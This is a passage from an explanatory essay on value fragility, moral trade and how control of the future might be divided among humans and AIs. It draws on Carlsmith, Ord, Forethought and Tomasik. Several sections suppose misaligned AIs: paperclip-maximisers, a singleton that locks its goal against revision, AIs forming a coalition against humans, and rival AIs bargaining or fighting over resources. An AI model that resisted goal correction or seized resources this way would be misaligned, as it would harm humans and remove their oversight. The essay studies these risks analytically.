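Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions to get from that result to the conclusion that the outcome is bad for the human. The first is that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible worlds at or above that level is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns to every attribute are enough to guarantee this, given some further assumptions about how utility and costs add up. The second is that some attribute missing from the robot's goal can fall far enough. For any level of utility, however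 low, there is a depth such that, if the attribute can fall below it, the human ends up at or below that level, whichever incomplete goal the robot has.

In their own, much less dramatic example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which is equivalent to the earlier sum of square roots. The best outcome has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only the sum of revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 and leaves the others at 0, for a total of 14.1. Users lose 29 percent of the utility they could have had, but they are worse off than at the start only if they started above 14.1.

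In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth criticizes the theorem on two grounds. First, it does not show that optimizing an incomplete goal makes things worse overall, because the ignored goods can fall only to their floors and the gain elsewhere may outweigh that loss. In Neth's example there are two goods, happiness and beauty, and a world with 2 of each has a utility of 4. An optimizer that cares only about happiness raises happiness to about 4.25 and lets beauty fall to 0, which is a slight improvement. Starting from 3 of each, the same outcome would be a loss. Second, the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although incomplete goals can do harm under those too. The theorem therefore gives less support to value fragility than its reputation suggests. The simpler companion result, that ignored attributes fall to their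 floors, holds up better, but it leaves open how much worse the world is without them.

An AI can cause disaster even if it leaves out nothing that humans value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railroad junction with two switches and four possible settings. Humans value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. An AI that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash. In a finite world where humans regard no outcome as perfect, one such error is always enough to cause disaster. If humans regard some outcomes as perfect, disaster is guaranteed however the AI optimizes only if it misjudges all of those outcomes and at least one more. The more outcomes people would be fully content with, the more the AI can misjudge before disaster is guaranteed.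 This favors satiable values, which many different worlds would satisfy completely.

Cross and colleagues also study AIs that care about every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In the ten-goods model, an AI might value each unit of the first good at 1.01 and each unit of every other good at 1, with no diminishing returns. It would then spend the whole budget on the first good, even though it values the others almost as much. The result is worth 32 percent of the best outcome under the sum of square roots and nothing under the geometric mean.

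These results show which goals could slip through training, but not how likely that is to happen. The continuous version of the railroad example relies on a thin spike in the AI's goal exactly where the human goal is lowest, which Cross and colleagues concede is not a natural result of training. They considered estimating the probability by assuming that simpler goals are more likely, but the estimate can be made arbitrarily high or low by changing the programming language used to measure simplicity.

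Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can leave unchanged the attributes it was not told about, or humans can revise its goal at short intervals. The second remedy no longer works once a singleton has used error-correcting code to lock its goal into every probe it launches, because nobody can then revise the goal.

### Many near misses

Dividing the future among many value systems keeps any single mistake from governing everything, but it may help little if none of the holders has quite the right values. Carlsmith uses the term multi-polar value fragility for the pessimistic view that if many agents optimize the future intensely for their own values, the result will have very little value by the standards of anyone whose exact values none of them shares. If this view is true, one AI with a slightly wrong goal would fill the universe with something as worthless to humans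 as paperclips, while several such AIs would fill one region with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks. Carlsmith grants that this mixture might be better than paperclips alone and wonders by how much, but for humans it would be hardly better at all.

The holders might also agree to merge their goals and act as one, which would be a form of compromise by a single system. Either way, anyone arguing against multipolar fragility has to explain why many wrong goals would produce something better than one wrong goal. Carlsmith has looked for explanations and found only ones he considers weak.

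The most common hope is that, among so many agents, one will happen to share one's values. Carlsmith replies that this changes the case, since the claim is about worlds where no agent does. Such a match would also be an unlikely coincidence if fragility requires it to be exact. A complicated AI that values hundreds of things is no safer than a simple one, because those things may not be the right ones.

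Competition might also prevent extreme optimization. If extreme optimization takes an agent from 90 percent of what it could get to 99.9999 percent, rivals might hold everyone below 90. Carlsmith could not think of a convincing example, and he notes that an agent always gets the most it can from the options it has, whether or not rivals have narrowed them, so a paperclip-maker that loses a tenth of its region to border disputes still turns the rest into paperclips.

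Another intuition is that agents who must deal with one another produce something healthier than each would alone, as in an ecosystem or a free society. People want considerate neighbors, so they reward considerate behavior, and a mixture of viewpoints catches things that a single mind overlooks. Carlsmith thinks the intuition deserves more work, but he does not see why the result should be better by an outsider's standards. Only those with power can reward consideration, so a group without power may not benefit.

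Agents could also come to value the boundaries themselves, so that each wants the others to run their own territory as they please. Such values would not be fragile in the ordinary way, since each agent would want the others to get what those others want. But respect for boundaries protects only those who already have a territory, and it is unclear whether AIs would keep this respect after long reflection.

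In the ten-goods model, suppose ten AIs each control a tenth of the budget and each ignores a different good. Every good then gets support from nine AIs and receives a tenth of the total, as humans would have chosen. If the geometric mean applies to totals for the whole universe, nothing is lost, whereas any one of these AIs in sole control would have reduced the value to zero. This works for goods that can exist in different places, such as works of art in one galaxy and wilderness in another, but not for goods that must come together in the same life. For example, having conscious beings in one region doesn't add value to discoveries that nobody experiences in another. The result also requires the AIs to make different mistakes, which AIs with a shared training method may not do.

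### Four cases compared

To see what a share adds, consider one value system. Let f be the worth, by its standards, of a region run by a near miss, divided by the worth of the same region run by a holder with exactly those values. This fraction is close to 0 if values are fragile and might be 0.95, the figure from the sum of square roots, if they are robust. Assume that the worth of separate regions adds up, and that a divided world has ten equal holders who do not fight or trade. As before, 1 percent of all resources run by a holder with the right values, or its equivalent, is enough for satiable values.

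| | Linear, fragile (f = 0) | Linear, robust (f = 0.95) | Satiable, fragile (f = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton with exactly the right goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Singleton slightly off | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ten holders, one with exactly the right values | 0.1 | 0.955 | 1 |
| Ten holders, all near misses | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

Values that are both satiable and robust get 1 in every row. A singleton with slightly wrong values scores the same in every column as a division among holders with slightly wrong values, so dividing control helps only if some holder has the right values. For linear values, a share s held by a holder with the right values adds s × (1 − f), which is all of s when values are fragile and almost nothing when they are robust. Fragility therefore strengthens the case for holding a share oneself but does little to support multipolarity in itself.

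The case for division also assumes, without stating it, that value is fragile. Satiable values preferred a guaranteed tenth to a one-in-ten chance of everything because the other nine chances were worth nothing. If an AI that misses the mark still produces a tolerable world, the gamble is worth 1 to them and division gains them nothing. Linear values remain indifferent whatever the value f of a world that misses the mark, because the gamble and the share are both worth 0.1 + 0.9f on average.

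The table treats all near misses as equally good, but some would be better than others. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of being tolerable, ten of them give a satiable value system a 65 percent chance that at least one region is tolerable. In that case having many agents helps, even though none of them shares its exact values. The benefit shrinks as values become more fragile. If only one near miss in a million is tolerable, ten of them raise the chance to one in a hundred thousand. So multipolarity alone helps most when values are neither very fragile nor very robust, and when the AIs' mistakes are unrelated. A value system that is badly hurt by the worst region, and not just helped by the best, may do better with fewer AIs.

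More fundamentally, the top row may be out of reach because people may not have one true set of values to which an AI's goal could be compared. *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a LessWrong post, disputes the assumption that they do. Any attempt to infer their values involves choices, such as what to do when a person says different things at different times. If that is right, matching someone's values "exactly" is not well defined, even for a single person.

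### Fragility between humans

The argument from extremal Goodhart isn't specific to AIs. Carlsmith asks what would stop it from applying to other people, and finds that the usual answers are assumptions. One of Yudkowsky's ruined futures has people living in experience machines, which give them wonderful experiences cut off from reality, but some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome it. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering, think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the former would fill the universe with bliss and the latter might prefer it empty. Ordinary selfishness is also enough to make people's values differ, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

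Researchers who expect AIs to end up with strange goals often argue that a mind is a tangle of impulses that could settle into any of many consistent sets of values. Carlsmith observes that this also describes people. Taken to the limit, the argument would lead each person to trust nobody else with the future, and not even their own later self, whose values might have changed after reading a book. He does not accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. But anyone who rejects the argument for humans needs to explain why it should hold for AIs trained on human behavior, and that explanation may limit how fragile AI values are too.

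If fragility holds between humans, speaking of one human share is misleading. Suppose that humanity consists of a hundred camps of equal size, each of which would find the others' ideal worlds worthless. An AI with a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity then has a 0.1 percent chance of being aligned with any particular camp, if it can serve only one. With 44 independent AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned with a given camp is about 4 percent, compared with the 99 percent calculated earlier for humanity as a whole. Reaching 90 percent would take about 2,300 AIs. An AI that divided its resources among the camps would avoid the problem, but it would itself be carrying out a compromise.

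Dividing a human share among people looks much better for satiable values than for linear ones. On Bostrom's lower estimate, a tenth of the reachable stars split equally among eight billion people comes to about 75 million stars each. That is ample for anyone who wants a good life in a good world, but close to nothing for someone whose values are linear and fragile, and the other people's stars have no value to that person. If a single government or company controlled the human share, the outcome for everyone else would depend on how closely its values resembled theirs.

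This is partly why Carlsmith sees alignment as a problem of the balance of power as well as of values. People have never had identical goals, and they live together partly because no one has been able to impose an ideal world on the rest. He does not think a balance among AIs would be enough by itself. He thinks goodness also needs at least enough strength to protect itself, though it does not have to rule.

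### The objection from ordinary life

In a comment under that essay, a reader disagrees, arguing that people are not always worse off when powerful beings with different values join the world. If they were, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. The commenter doubts that anyone would be better off, even selfishly, on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, although each person would have ten times as much relative power. A more general version of the argument is that the rest of humanity could easily rob or kill a selfish individual but almost never does. Laws, norms and ordinary decency leave that person with a small part of the world's wealth and a tolerable life, and AIs far stronger than humans might treat humans the same way.

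The objection is a good argument against the idea that any weak party among agents with different values is doomed. But the selfish individual in the story has property, and courts that defend it. This matches the table's case of a small holder with satiable values, which does well even under full fragility. The story gives little evidence about a division in which no holder has one's values.

Some reasons for the restraint may not carry over. Nearly every person belongs to some minority and has an interest in rules that protect minorities. Most people can offer work or something else that others want, and they share a culture with their neighbors. The commenter concedes that things could go very badly if AIs were warlike, stood outside human culture or formed a natural coalition against humans. Yudkowsky expects that humans would have nothing to trade and no means of defense. Ordinary life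 also takes place in situations where human values still mostly favor the same actions, so it is poor evidence about agents able to rearrange galaxies.

The historical record is mixed. Forethought notes that since the agricultural revolution most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments. Farm animals are perhaps the closest existing example of beings whose interests have almost no power behind them, and tens of billions of them live in misery each year.

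The objection does show that an AI needs to care only a little about satiable values to satisfy them. Suppose an AI wants paperclips but gives a small weight w to human contentment, on a scale where turning the whole universe into paperclips counts as 1 and complete human contentment counts as w. If humans need 1 percent of all resources, the AI will provide them whenever w is above 0.01. If they need only one solar system out of 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> stars, almost any positive weight is enough. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that a world run by an agent that maximizes human values plus something else can be good, and that the fragile part is defining the human values correctly.

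If human values are linear, the same AI provides nothing unless w is greater than 1, because otherwise every star is worth more to it as paperclips. Carlsmith adds that kindness can also fail because the kind party doesn't know what the other wants or has competing priorities, as with a person who wishes ants well but never does anything for them. A singleton could also be kind. Having many independent AIs would make it more likely that at least one is kind, but this helps only if the kind one has enough power to protect the people it cares about.

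## Moral trade between value systems

Groups with different values can gain from trade even if they care nothing for one another. For groups whose values are linear in resources, trade may decide whether compromise is better than a singleton. Such a group values a secure tenth of all resources no more than a one-in-ten chance at everything, so it does better under compromise only if it can turn its tenth into more than a tenth of what it wants.

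In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gave the name "moral trade" to exchanges made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Each side does something the other cares about more, and both think the world is better for it.

### Victoria and Paul

In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty. He thinks animals don't matter morally, and he eats meat mostly because it is convenient. Victoria cares about poverty too, but gives only about $100 a year. They agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty and that he will become a vegetarian. Either can end the deal at any time.

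Paul accepts a small inconvenience and gets several hundred extra dollars a year to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and neither has persuaded the other of anything.

Parties who directly oppose each other can also trade, as long as they agree about something else. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights group and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control group. If the two donations would cancel out, both should prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, even if they approve of Oxfam only mildly. They can still trade despite some disagreement about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective, each sees the two donations as equivalent to a $500 gift to their own side. They should still trade if both think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign. The sums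 don't have to match either. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, each could redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could give the other $9,000 to gun control as before.

Sometimes every simple deal leaves one side worse off. Suppose two people can spend Sunday on separate projects, which is worth 1 to each, or work together on one project, which is worth 3 to the person whose project it is and 0.9 to the other. Neither will agree to join the other's project. But if they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 1.95, so both should accept. Ord also suggests a side payment, in which the person whose project they choose redirects some charitable giving to the other's favorite cause. In the case Ord draws, this does better than the coin toss unless the payments quickly lose value as they grow.

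### Trust and enforcement

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle, and distinguishes two kinds. One is factual trust, which is confidence that the other party is keeping the bargain. Victoria can't watch Paul's meals, and each of them would do better by cheating while the other complied. Annual checks help, because a party who expects the arrangement to continue has a reason not to spoil it. The parties can also put money in escrow and forfeit it if they break the deal. Similarly, under contract law, courts don't force an actor to make a film, but backing out costs the actor money.

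Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the same thing anyway. If Paul was already going to give up meat, Victoria gains nothing from the trade. Paul himself may not know what he would have done in five years' time. Ord thinks contract law cannot solve this problem and that long agreements make it worse. The problem is smallest in short deals between friends, or between people of known character.

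Advanced AI might remove much of the first problem. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad" contracts possible and to make finding and negotiating deals almost effortless. These contracts would matter a great deal to an agent that judges acts only by their results. As Ord points out, such an agent would usually think it wrong to keep its side of a bargain once the other side had kept its own, unless breaking it brought a penalty or a loss of reputation. A paperclip-maker would reason the same way. But an unbreakable contract does not establish what a party would have done without it.

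Moral trade can also reward bad behavior. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. Ord expects people to withdraw such offers if they do more harm than good. An offer to stop becomes a threat when a party causes the harm in order to demand payment, and such threats are one drawback of a divided world. Trades can also hurt outsiders. A bargain that two AIs both prefer may be worse for humans who had no part in it.

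People already make moral trades, but practical problems easily get in the way. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites matched voters who wanted to swap votes across state lines. In a typical swap, a Ralph Nader supporter in a closely contested state voted for Al Gore, and a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Gore gained a vote where it could matter, and Nader still got one toward the 5 percent he needed for federal funding. Some of the sites closed for fear of prosecution, though a federal appeals court later ruled in favor of such swaps.

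In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to pair donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, and accounts of the reason differ. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on a request for legal advice, and presumes that the site closed because of unresolved legal questions. Pelc, in *Who’s Afraid of Moral Trade?*, reports that the commission eventually approved the platform, which then failed for lack of money. Pelc also describes a larger and more successful kind of trade. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 such swaps have followed.

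### Whether people would agree to trade

Pelc ran two survey experiments on whether Americans would accept deals with political opponents. In the first, 2,244 people imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposite cause. In the scenario, a friend suggests that both instead give their money to a charity the respondent had already chosen from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. For half the sample the cause was a political party, and for the other half it was one side of the abortion debate. In the party group, 86.2 percent agreed to the deal, compared with 73 percent in the abortion group.

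Distrust was the most common specific worry, as Ord's analysis would suggest. A quarter of respondents said their main reason to hesitate was doubt that Taylor would keep the bargain. Sixteen percent thought people should not make deals over political or moral beliefs, and 8 percent felt they would be betraying their own. That last worry was three times as common for abortion as for party politics. Pelc had also shown half the respondents a short description of vote trading in Congress, expecting it to make the idea seem normal, but it made them less willing to trade. The effect was strongest among people who judge acts by duty, and absent among those who judge them mainly by consequences.

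Pelc designed the second experiment to make the deal less attractive. It surveyed 2,139 self-described Democrats and Republicans from November 1 to 4, 2024, just before the presidential election, and the charity was a program to conserve public parks. About 83 percent still accepted the deal, including 88 percent of moderate partisans and 78 percent of strong ones. Pelc's model predicts that a more committed opponent should be a more attractive partner, since persuading that opponent not to donate achieves more, but describing the opponent as strongly committed made no measurable difference. Pelc suggests that reluctance to deal with committed opponents may have canceled the extra gain. Telling participants that the other side had accepted did not reliably make them warmer toward it.

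The money in these experiments was imaginary, so agreeing cost nothing. Strong partisans, who are most likely to donate in real life, were the least willing to agree. The surveys are decent evidence that most people don't object in principle to trading with moral opponents, but they give little indication of how much anyone would give up.

### Wanting different places and times

In each of these trades, one party gives up something it values less than the other does. Space resources offer many such trades. According to Forethought, some groups may want planets like Earth, or unusually beautiful regions. Others may care about getting resources soon, or accept the risk that aliens already occupy a distant galaxy. If most people want a happy human civilization and a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy,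 and each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

Nardo develops this idea in *Stratified Utopia*. Mundane values, such as raising children or being admired by friends, can be satisfied with modest resources near Earth and in the near future. Exotic values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, count every place and time equally. Devoting 99 percent of the cosmos to exotic values would therefore satisfy them 99 percent as well as devoting all of it. Mundane values would be satisfied about as well by the remaining 1 percent as by the whole cosmos, provided it is the 1 percent nearest home. The future could then have layers, with something like present human life at the center and stranger arrangements further out.

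In Nardo's numerical example, the mundane side values all nearby resources at 100 and all distant ones at 1, and the exotic side does the reverse. If each side has half of both, each gets a value of 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If they trade so that the mundane side has everything nearby and the exotic side has everything distant, each gets 100. The trade nearly doubles the value each side gets without adding any resources.

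Nardo gives the arrangement a probability of about 5 percent, which is the product of rough estimates for four premises.

| Premise | Nardo's estimate | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% | The allocation harms the values it should serve, or everyone dies first |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% | One value system dominates, or misaligned AIs compete for the stars |
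| The two kinds of values still want different resources | 45% | Mundane values come to want distant resources too |
| The division lasts | 30% | Contracts prove unenforceable, or attack is easier than defense |

Nardo calls the multiplication naive and, in a reply to a reader, put the likelihood of the complete and lasting arrangement at 5 to 10 percent, which does not rule out partial trades along the same lines. That reader objected that the essay works backward from an appealing future to reasons for expecting it, and Nardo accepted the criticism as fair. The reader also pointed out that some people find each other's ideals hateful. One person sees wild nature as a pit of suffering, while another would find a world managed by AI a kind of torture. Nardo answered that people who hold the first view usually care about suffering everywhere, and so care much more about distant resources than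 about Earth. Nardo had no similar answer for contested holy sites such as the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built and others would mourn the loss of the existing Al-Aqsa Mosque.

A linear holder could gain a lot from having satiable neighbors. Suppose ten holders each have 10 percent of all resources, nine of them need only 1 percent each, and the last has linear values. Together, the nine have 81 percent of all resources that they barely want and would presumably trade away for little in return. The linear holder could then end up with as much as 91 percent, instead of the 10 percent it started with. If all ten have linear values and don't mind where their resources are, none of them has resources to spare.

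### Hybrid goods

People whose values are linear in resources can still gain from trade if one use of resources serves two views at once. For example, someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares only about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good, and describes two value systems as resource-compatible when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both.

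Let h be the value of the hybrid per unit of resources, where 1 is the best possible use by each side's standards. If each side has half the resources and they make no deal, each gets 0.5. If they pool everything, each gets h. The deal is therefore worthwhile only if h is above 0.5, and at most it doubles what each side gets. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) similarly argues that a hundredfold gain would require a single good that is nearly ideal by a hundred different standards, and that such a good probably doesn't exist in most cases.

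Reaching even one half may be hard for two linear views. If value is fragile, the arrangements of matter that most efficiently produce bliss and wisdom are probably very different, and a mixture may be poor at producing either. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think large gains from trade between linear views are unlikely.

People with similar views may gain even less from trade than people with dissimilar ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob cannot worship both gods in a single act, so they have little to offer each other. A shrine in a protected forest, however, might please both Annie and Claudia. Pelc reaches a related conclusion about ordinary politics, where a vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software can easily trade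 because each is nearly indifferent to the other's cause. Polarization makes such pairs rarer by grouping causes into two opposing bundles.

Yet concessions that require so little sacrifice may not exist at the scale of galaxies. The vegetarian loses almost nothing by switching software, while a paperclip-maker that gives up a galaxy loses all the paperclips it could have made there.

### Moral public goods

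Linear holders have better prospects if they all care a little about the same thing. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty. The term comes from Paul Christiano's essay *Moral public goods*, which describes an imaginary kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Every noble would like all the nobles to give to the peasants, but no noble cares enough to give alone. One reader doubted that real people are both charitable enough to vote for redistribution and too selfish to make a single gift.

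Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives a simple condition for when such a deal is worthwhile. Let each of N people have the utility

u = x + m × y,

where x is what they spend on their private goal, y is what everyone together spends on the shared good, and m is how much they value a unit of the shared good compared with a unit of the private one. If everyone gives one unit, each person loses 1 and gains m × N. Nobody loses by the deal if m × N is at least 1, which is the same as N ≥ 1/m.

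With m = 0.05, the threshold is 20 people. If a hundred people have one unit each, each gets 0.05 × 100 = 5 when they all fund the shared good, compared with 1 when they spend privately. Ten people would get only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 each from the shared good, so they should spend privately. In Forethought's example, a million people each value the shared good a thousandth as much as their private goal, so each gets a thousand times as much value if they all fund the shared good.

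Unlike a hybrid good, the shared good can be far from ideal by everyone's standards, and the gain keeps growing as more people join. In another example, the outcome depends heavily on whether people act together. Total wealth is $100 trillion, and people can spend it on basic needs, on simulated copies of themselves that nobody else values, or on a shared good such as new flourishing civilizations. Basic needs have diminishing returns. A dollar spent on copies is worth 0.025 to the person who spends it, while a dollar spent on the shared good is worth five trillionths to each person.

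| Who decides | Basic needs | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | The rest | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In the last row, each dollar a person gives brings ten billion dollars to the shared good. That is worth 0.05 to the giver, twice as much as a copy.

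The obstacle is free-riding. In the group of a hundred, a person who keeps their unit while the other 99 give gets 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95 instead of 5. Everyone has the same incentive, and if all keep their unit, each gets only 1. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can fix this, even with superintelligent help. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs fails if one person refuses. If it needs only 90 percent to sign, each person can hope that enough others will. People could even change their own values in advance to stop caring about the shared good, and then contribute nothing while others funded it.

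Forethought therefore prefers governments that can tax. It wants power spread among many people, but not among millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute. A tax authority that nobody could defy would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so the largest gains from trade may require the kind of central power that dividing power was meant to avoid.

Spreading power does not always increase spending on shared goods. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and m = 0.05, and each person first wants one unit for private use and beyond that values only the shared good. A single ruler keeps 1 unit and spends 99 on the shared good. Ten people keep 1 each and spend 90. A hundred people spend nothing on it if they act separately and all 100 if they act together. Forethought also notes that people today seem to give a fairly fixed part of their budget to moral causes whatever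 the price. If that habit lasted, people would not spend more on shared goods when they became cheaper.

A single ruler might also have trading partners elsewhere in the universe. Some decision theorists hold that if it contains vast numbers of agents who reason alike, each one's choice is evidence about what the others choose. If so, a dictator who funds a widely valued good can expect many similar agents to do the same, and therefore has no reason to free-ride. Forethought takes this possibility seriously, but the argument depends on disputed assumptions about rational choice and about how similar distant agents are.

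### How many powerholders

*The value of moral diversity* examines how many people should share control of the future if the aim is a nearly ideal outcome. The model assumes that the correct moral view is linear and that trade works well. It begins with three types of powerholder.

- Committed altruists, whom Forethought calls bodhisattvas, want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds.
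- Rivals also have linear values, but want something incompatible, such as untouched space or copies of themselves.
- Easygoers are content with a good life in or near the Milky Way and care little about the rest.

In the model, the powerholders auction off space after explosive growth in AI capabilities. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby regions, while distant galaxies stay cheap and go to the altruists and rivals. If there are B altruists and R rivals with equal wealth, the altruists get B/(B + R) of the distant resources. The value of the future is this fraction, or zero if there are no altruists.

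Now let p be the proportion of altruists among people in general and q the proportion of rivals. With few powerholders, there will probably be neither an altruist nor a rival among them, and each additional person is another chance of an altruist. With many, the altruists' expected share settles at p/(p + q). Adding still more people makes the result more predictable but doesn't raise the average. For N powerholders, the expected value is

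[1 − (1 − p − q)<sup>N</sup>] × p/(p + q).

Forethought then adds destroyers, who would wreck everything if they could, for example by triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. A single destroyer reduces the value to zero. The table uses Forethought's illustrative rate of one altruist and one rival per 10,000 people, and the last column adds one destroyer per 100,000.

| Number of powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
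|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | practically 0 |

The model's results depend heavily on trade, as the first two rows show. Without trade, an equal division among any number of people would give the altruists 0.01 percent on average, the same as a single randomly chosen ruler would. With trade and no destroyers, a wide division is worth 5,000 times as much, because easygoers trade away nearly all of space. Even people with linear values would then strongly prefer division.

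Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is about 10,000 to 1,000,000. The top of the range comes from the model without destroyers and from a similar calculation about moral public goods, which suggests that gains continue up to about a million people. Including destroyers lowers the number toward 10,000. Forethought also thinks powerholders would reflect better on their values if there were more of them. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, but most of that problem disappears with ten to a hundred powerholders who hold different views. Up to about 10,000, each additional person also makes it more likely that someone will seriously search rare moral ideas for insights that others have missed.

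All of these numbers depend on guesses. Forethought estimates the proportion of altruists by multiplying three: 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good, 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and 1 to 100 percent of that smaller group start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from one person in a million to one in four. Forethought's estimate for destroyers, which it calls a wild guess, ranges from one in 100 million to one in 10,000.

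The best number of powerholders is about 5,500 at the high end of the destroyer estimate and about 50,000 at the low end, if altruists and rivals are each one in 10,000. The proportion of altruists and rivals matters more. With destroyers at one in 100,000, the best number is about 380 if altruists and rivals are each one in a hundred, and about 91,000 if they are each one in a million.

The true number may be higher, for several reasons. Forethought doubts that a single person could destroy everything, since the others could demand proof of peaceful intentions before letting anyone leave the solar system. Its model also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of coups to put bad people in charge. Finally, the model assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living people do, but a small group that seized power together would probably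 be much more alike, as would AIs with a shared training method.

### When satisfied people want more

The easygoers may not stay easygoing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people after the arrival of superintelligence to be millions or billions of times richer than people today. Once their modest wants are met, they will spend the rest on their remaining wants, which may have no limit. Even self-interested wants can be unlimited. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or insist on larger works of art than a rival's. Wealth also doesn't seem to make people much more generous. Billionaires' philanthropy comes to about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5 percent return.

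In the powerholder model, this turns easygoers into rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess, very roughly, that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with nearly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 10,000 is an altruist, then about one in 1,000 of those competing for distant galaxies would be. Even if the altruists all agreed with one another, they would get about 0.1 percent of the distant resources instead of half, and most of the gains from trade would be lost.

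The timing of a deal could therefore matter as much as its terms. If people bargained now, many could get most of what they want from the few goods they care about and would give up the distant galaxies in exchange for very little. Once they are rich and want those galaxies, they will demand much more in return. But an early deal would divide the universe before anyone had thought much about what is worth wanting, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count irreversible early decisions among the main ways to miss a nearly ideal future.

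## Bargaining among AIs with different goals

Moral trade works best between parties that want different things. Two AIs that both want as many stars as possible have nothing to trade, and each may be tempted to take all of them by force. But they may do better by dividing the stars, because war is risky and destroys some of what they are fighting over.

### Why rivals may prefer to settle

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to build the first AI able to control the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the animal suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. The movements are equally strong, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

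Suppose the welfarists instead offer to remove only 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every species and add robots and simulations that feel no pain. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as complete victory. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of 50 on average.

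The terms of a compromise depend on each side's power. A side with a 20 percent chance of winning the race can hold out for a deal worth at least 20 percent of what winning would be worth to it, but it cannot claim an equal say just because equality seems fair. A movement that expects to grow may want to wait before making a deal, a choice Tomasik compares to a startup deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and two years later its market value was lower than that.

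Both movements gain because each can satisfy its most important wishes first, so partial control brings more than a proportional part of the value. With linear values, a share of the resources brings only a proportional share of the value. If a paperclip-maker has twice the power of a staple-maker, a guaranteed two thirds of all resources is worth exactly as much to it as a two-thirds chance of everything, so neither side strictly gains from a settlement, as Tomasik acknowledges in a footnote. Both can gain if they want different resources, such as planets for iron and stars for energy, or if fighting wastes resources. If war destroys a fifth of everything, the paperclip-maker can expect 53 percent from fighting and the staple-maker 27 percent, so keeping the peace leaves another 20 percent for them to share.

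Some agents would rather gamble for all resources than split them. Tomasik's example is an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter gives this agent a quarter of the maximum value, while an even chance at all of it has an expected value of half the maximum. Two equally strong agents of this kind would prefer war to an equal split unless the war destroyed more than 29 percent of all resources. They could avoid the destruction by tossing a coin for everything, but the loser would then want to fight.

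### Two ways to divide the gains

The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. A party will reject any deal that leaves it worse off than that. Usually many deals would leave everyone better off, and the parties have to choose among them.

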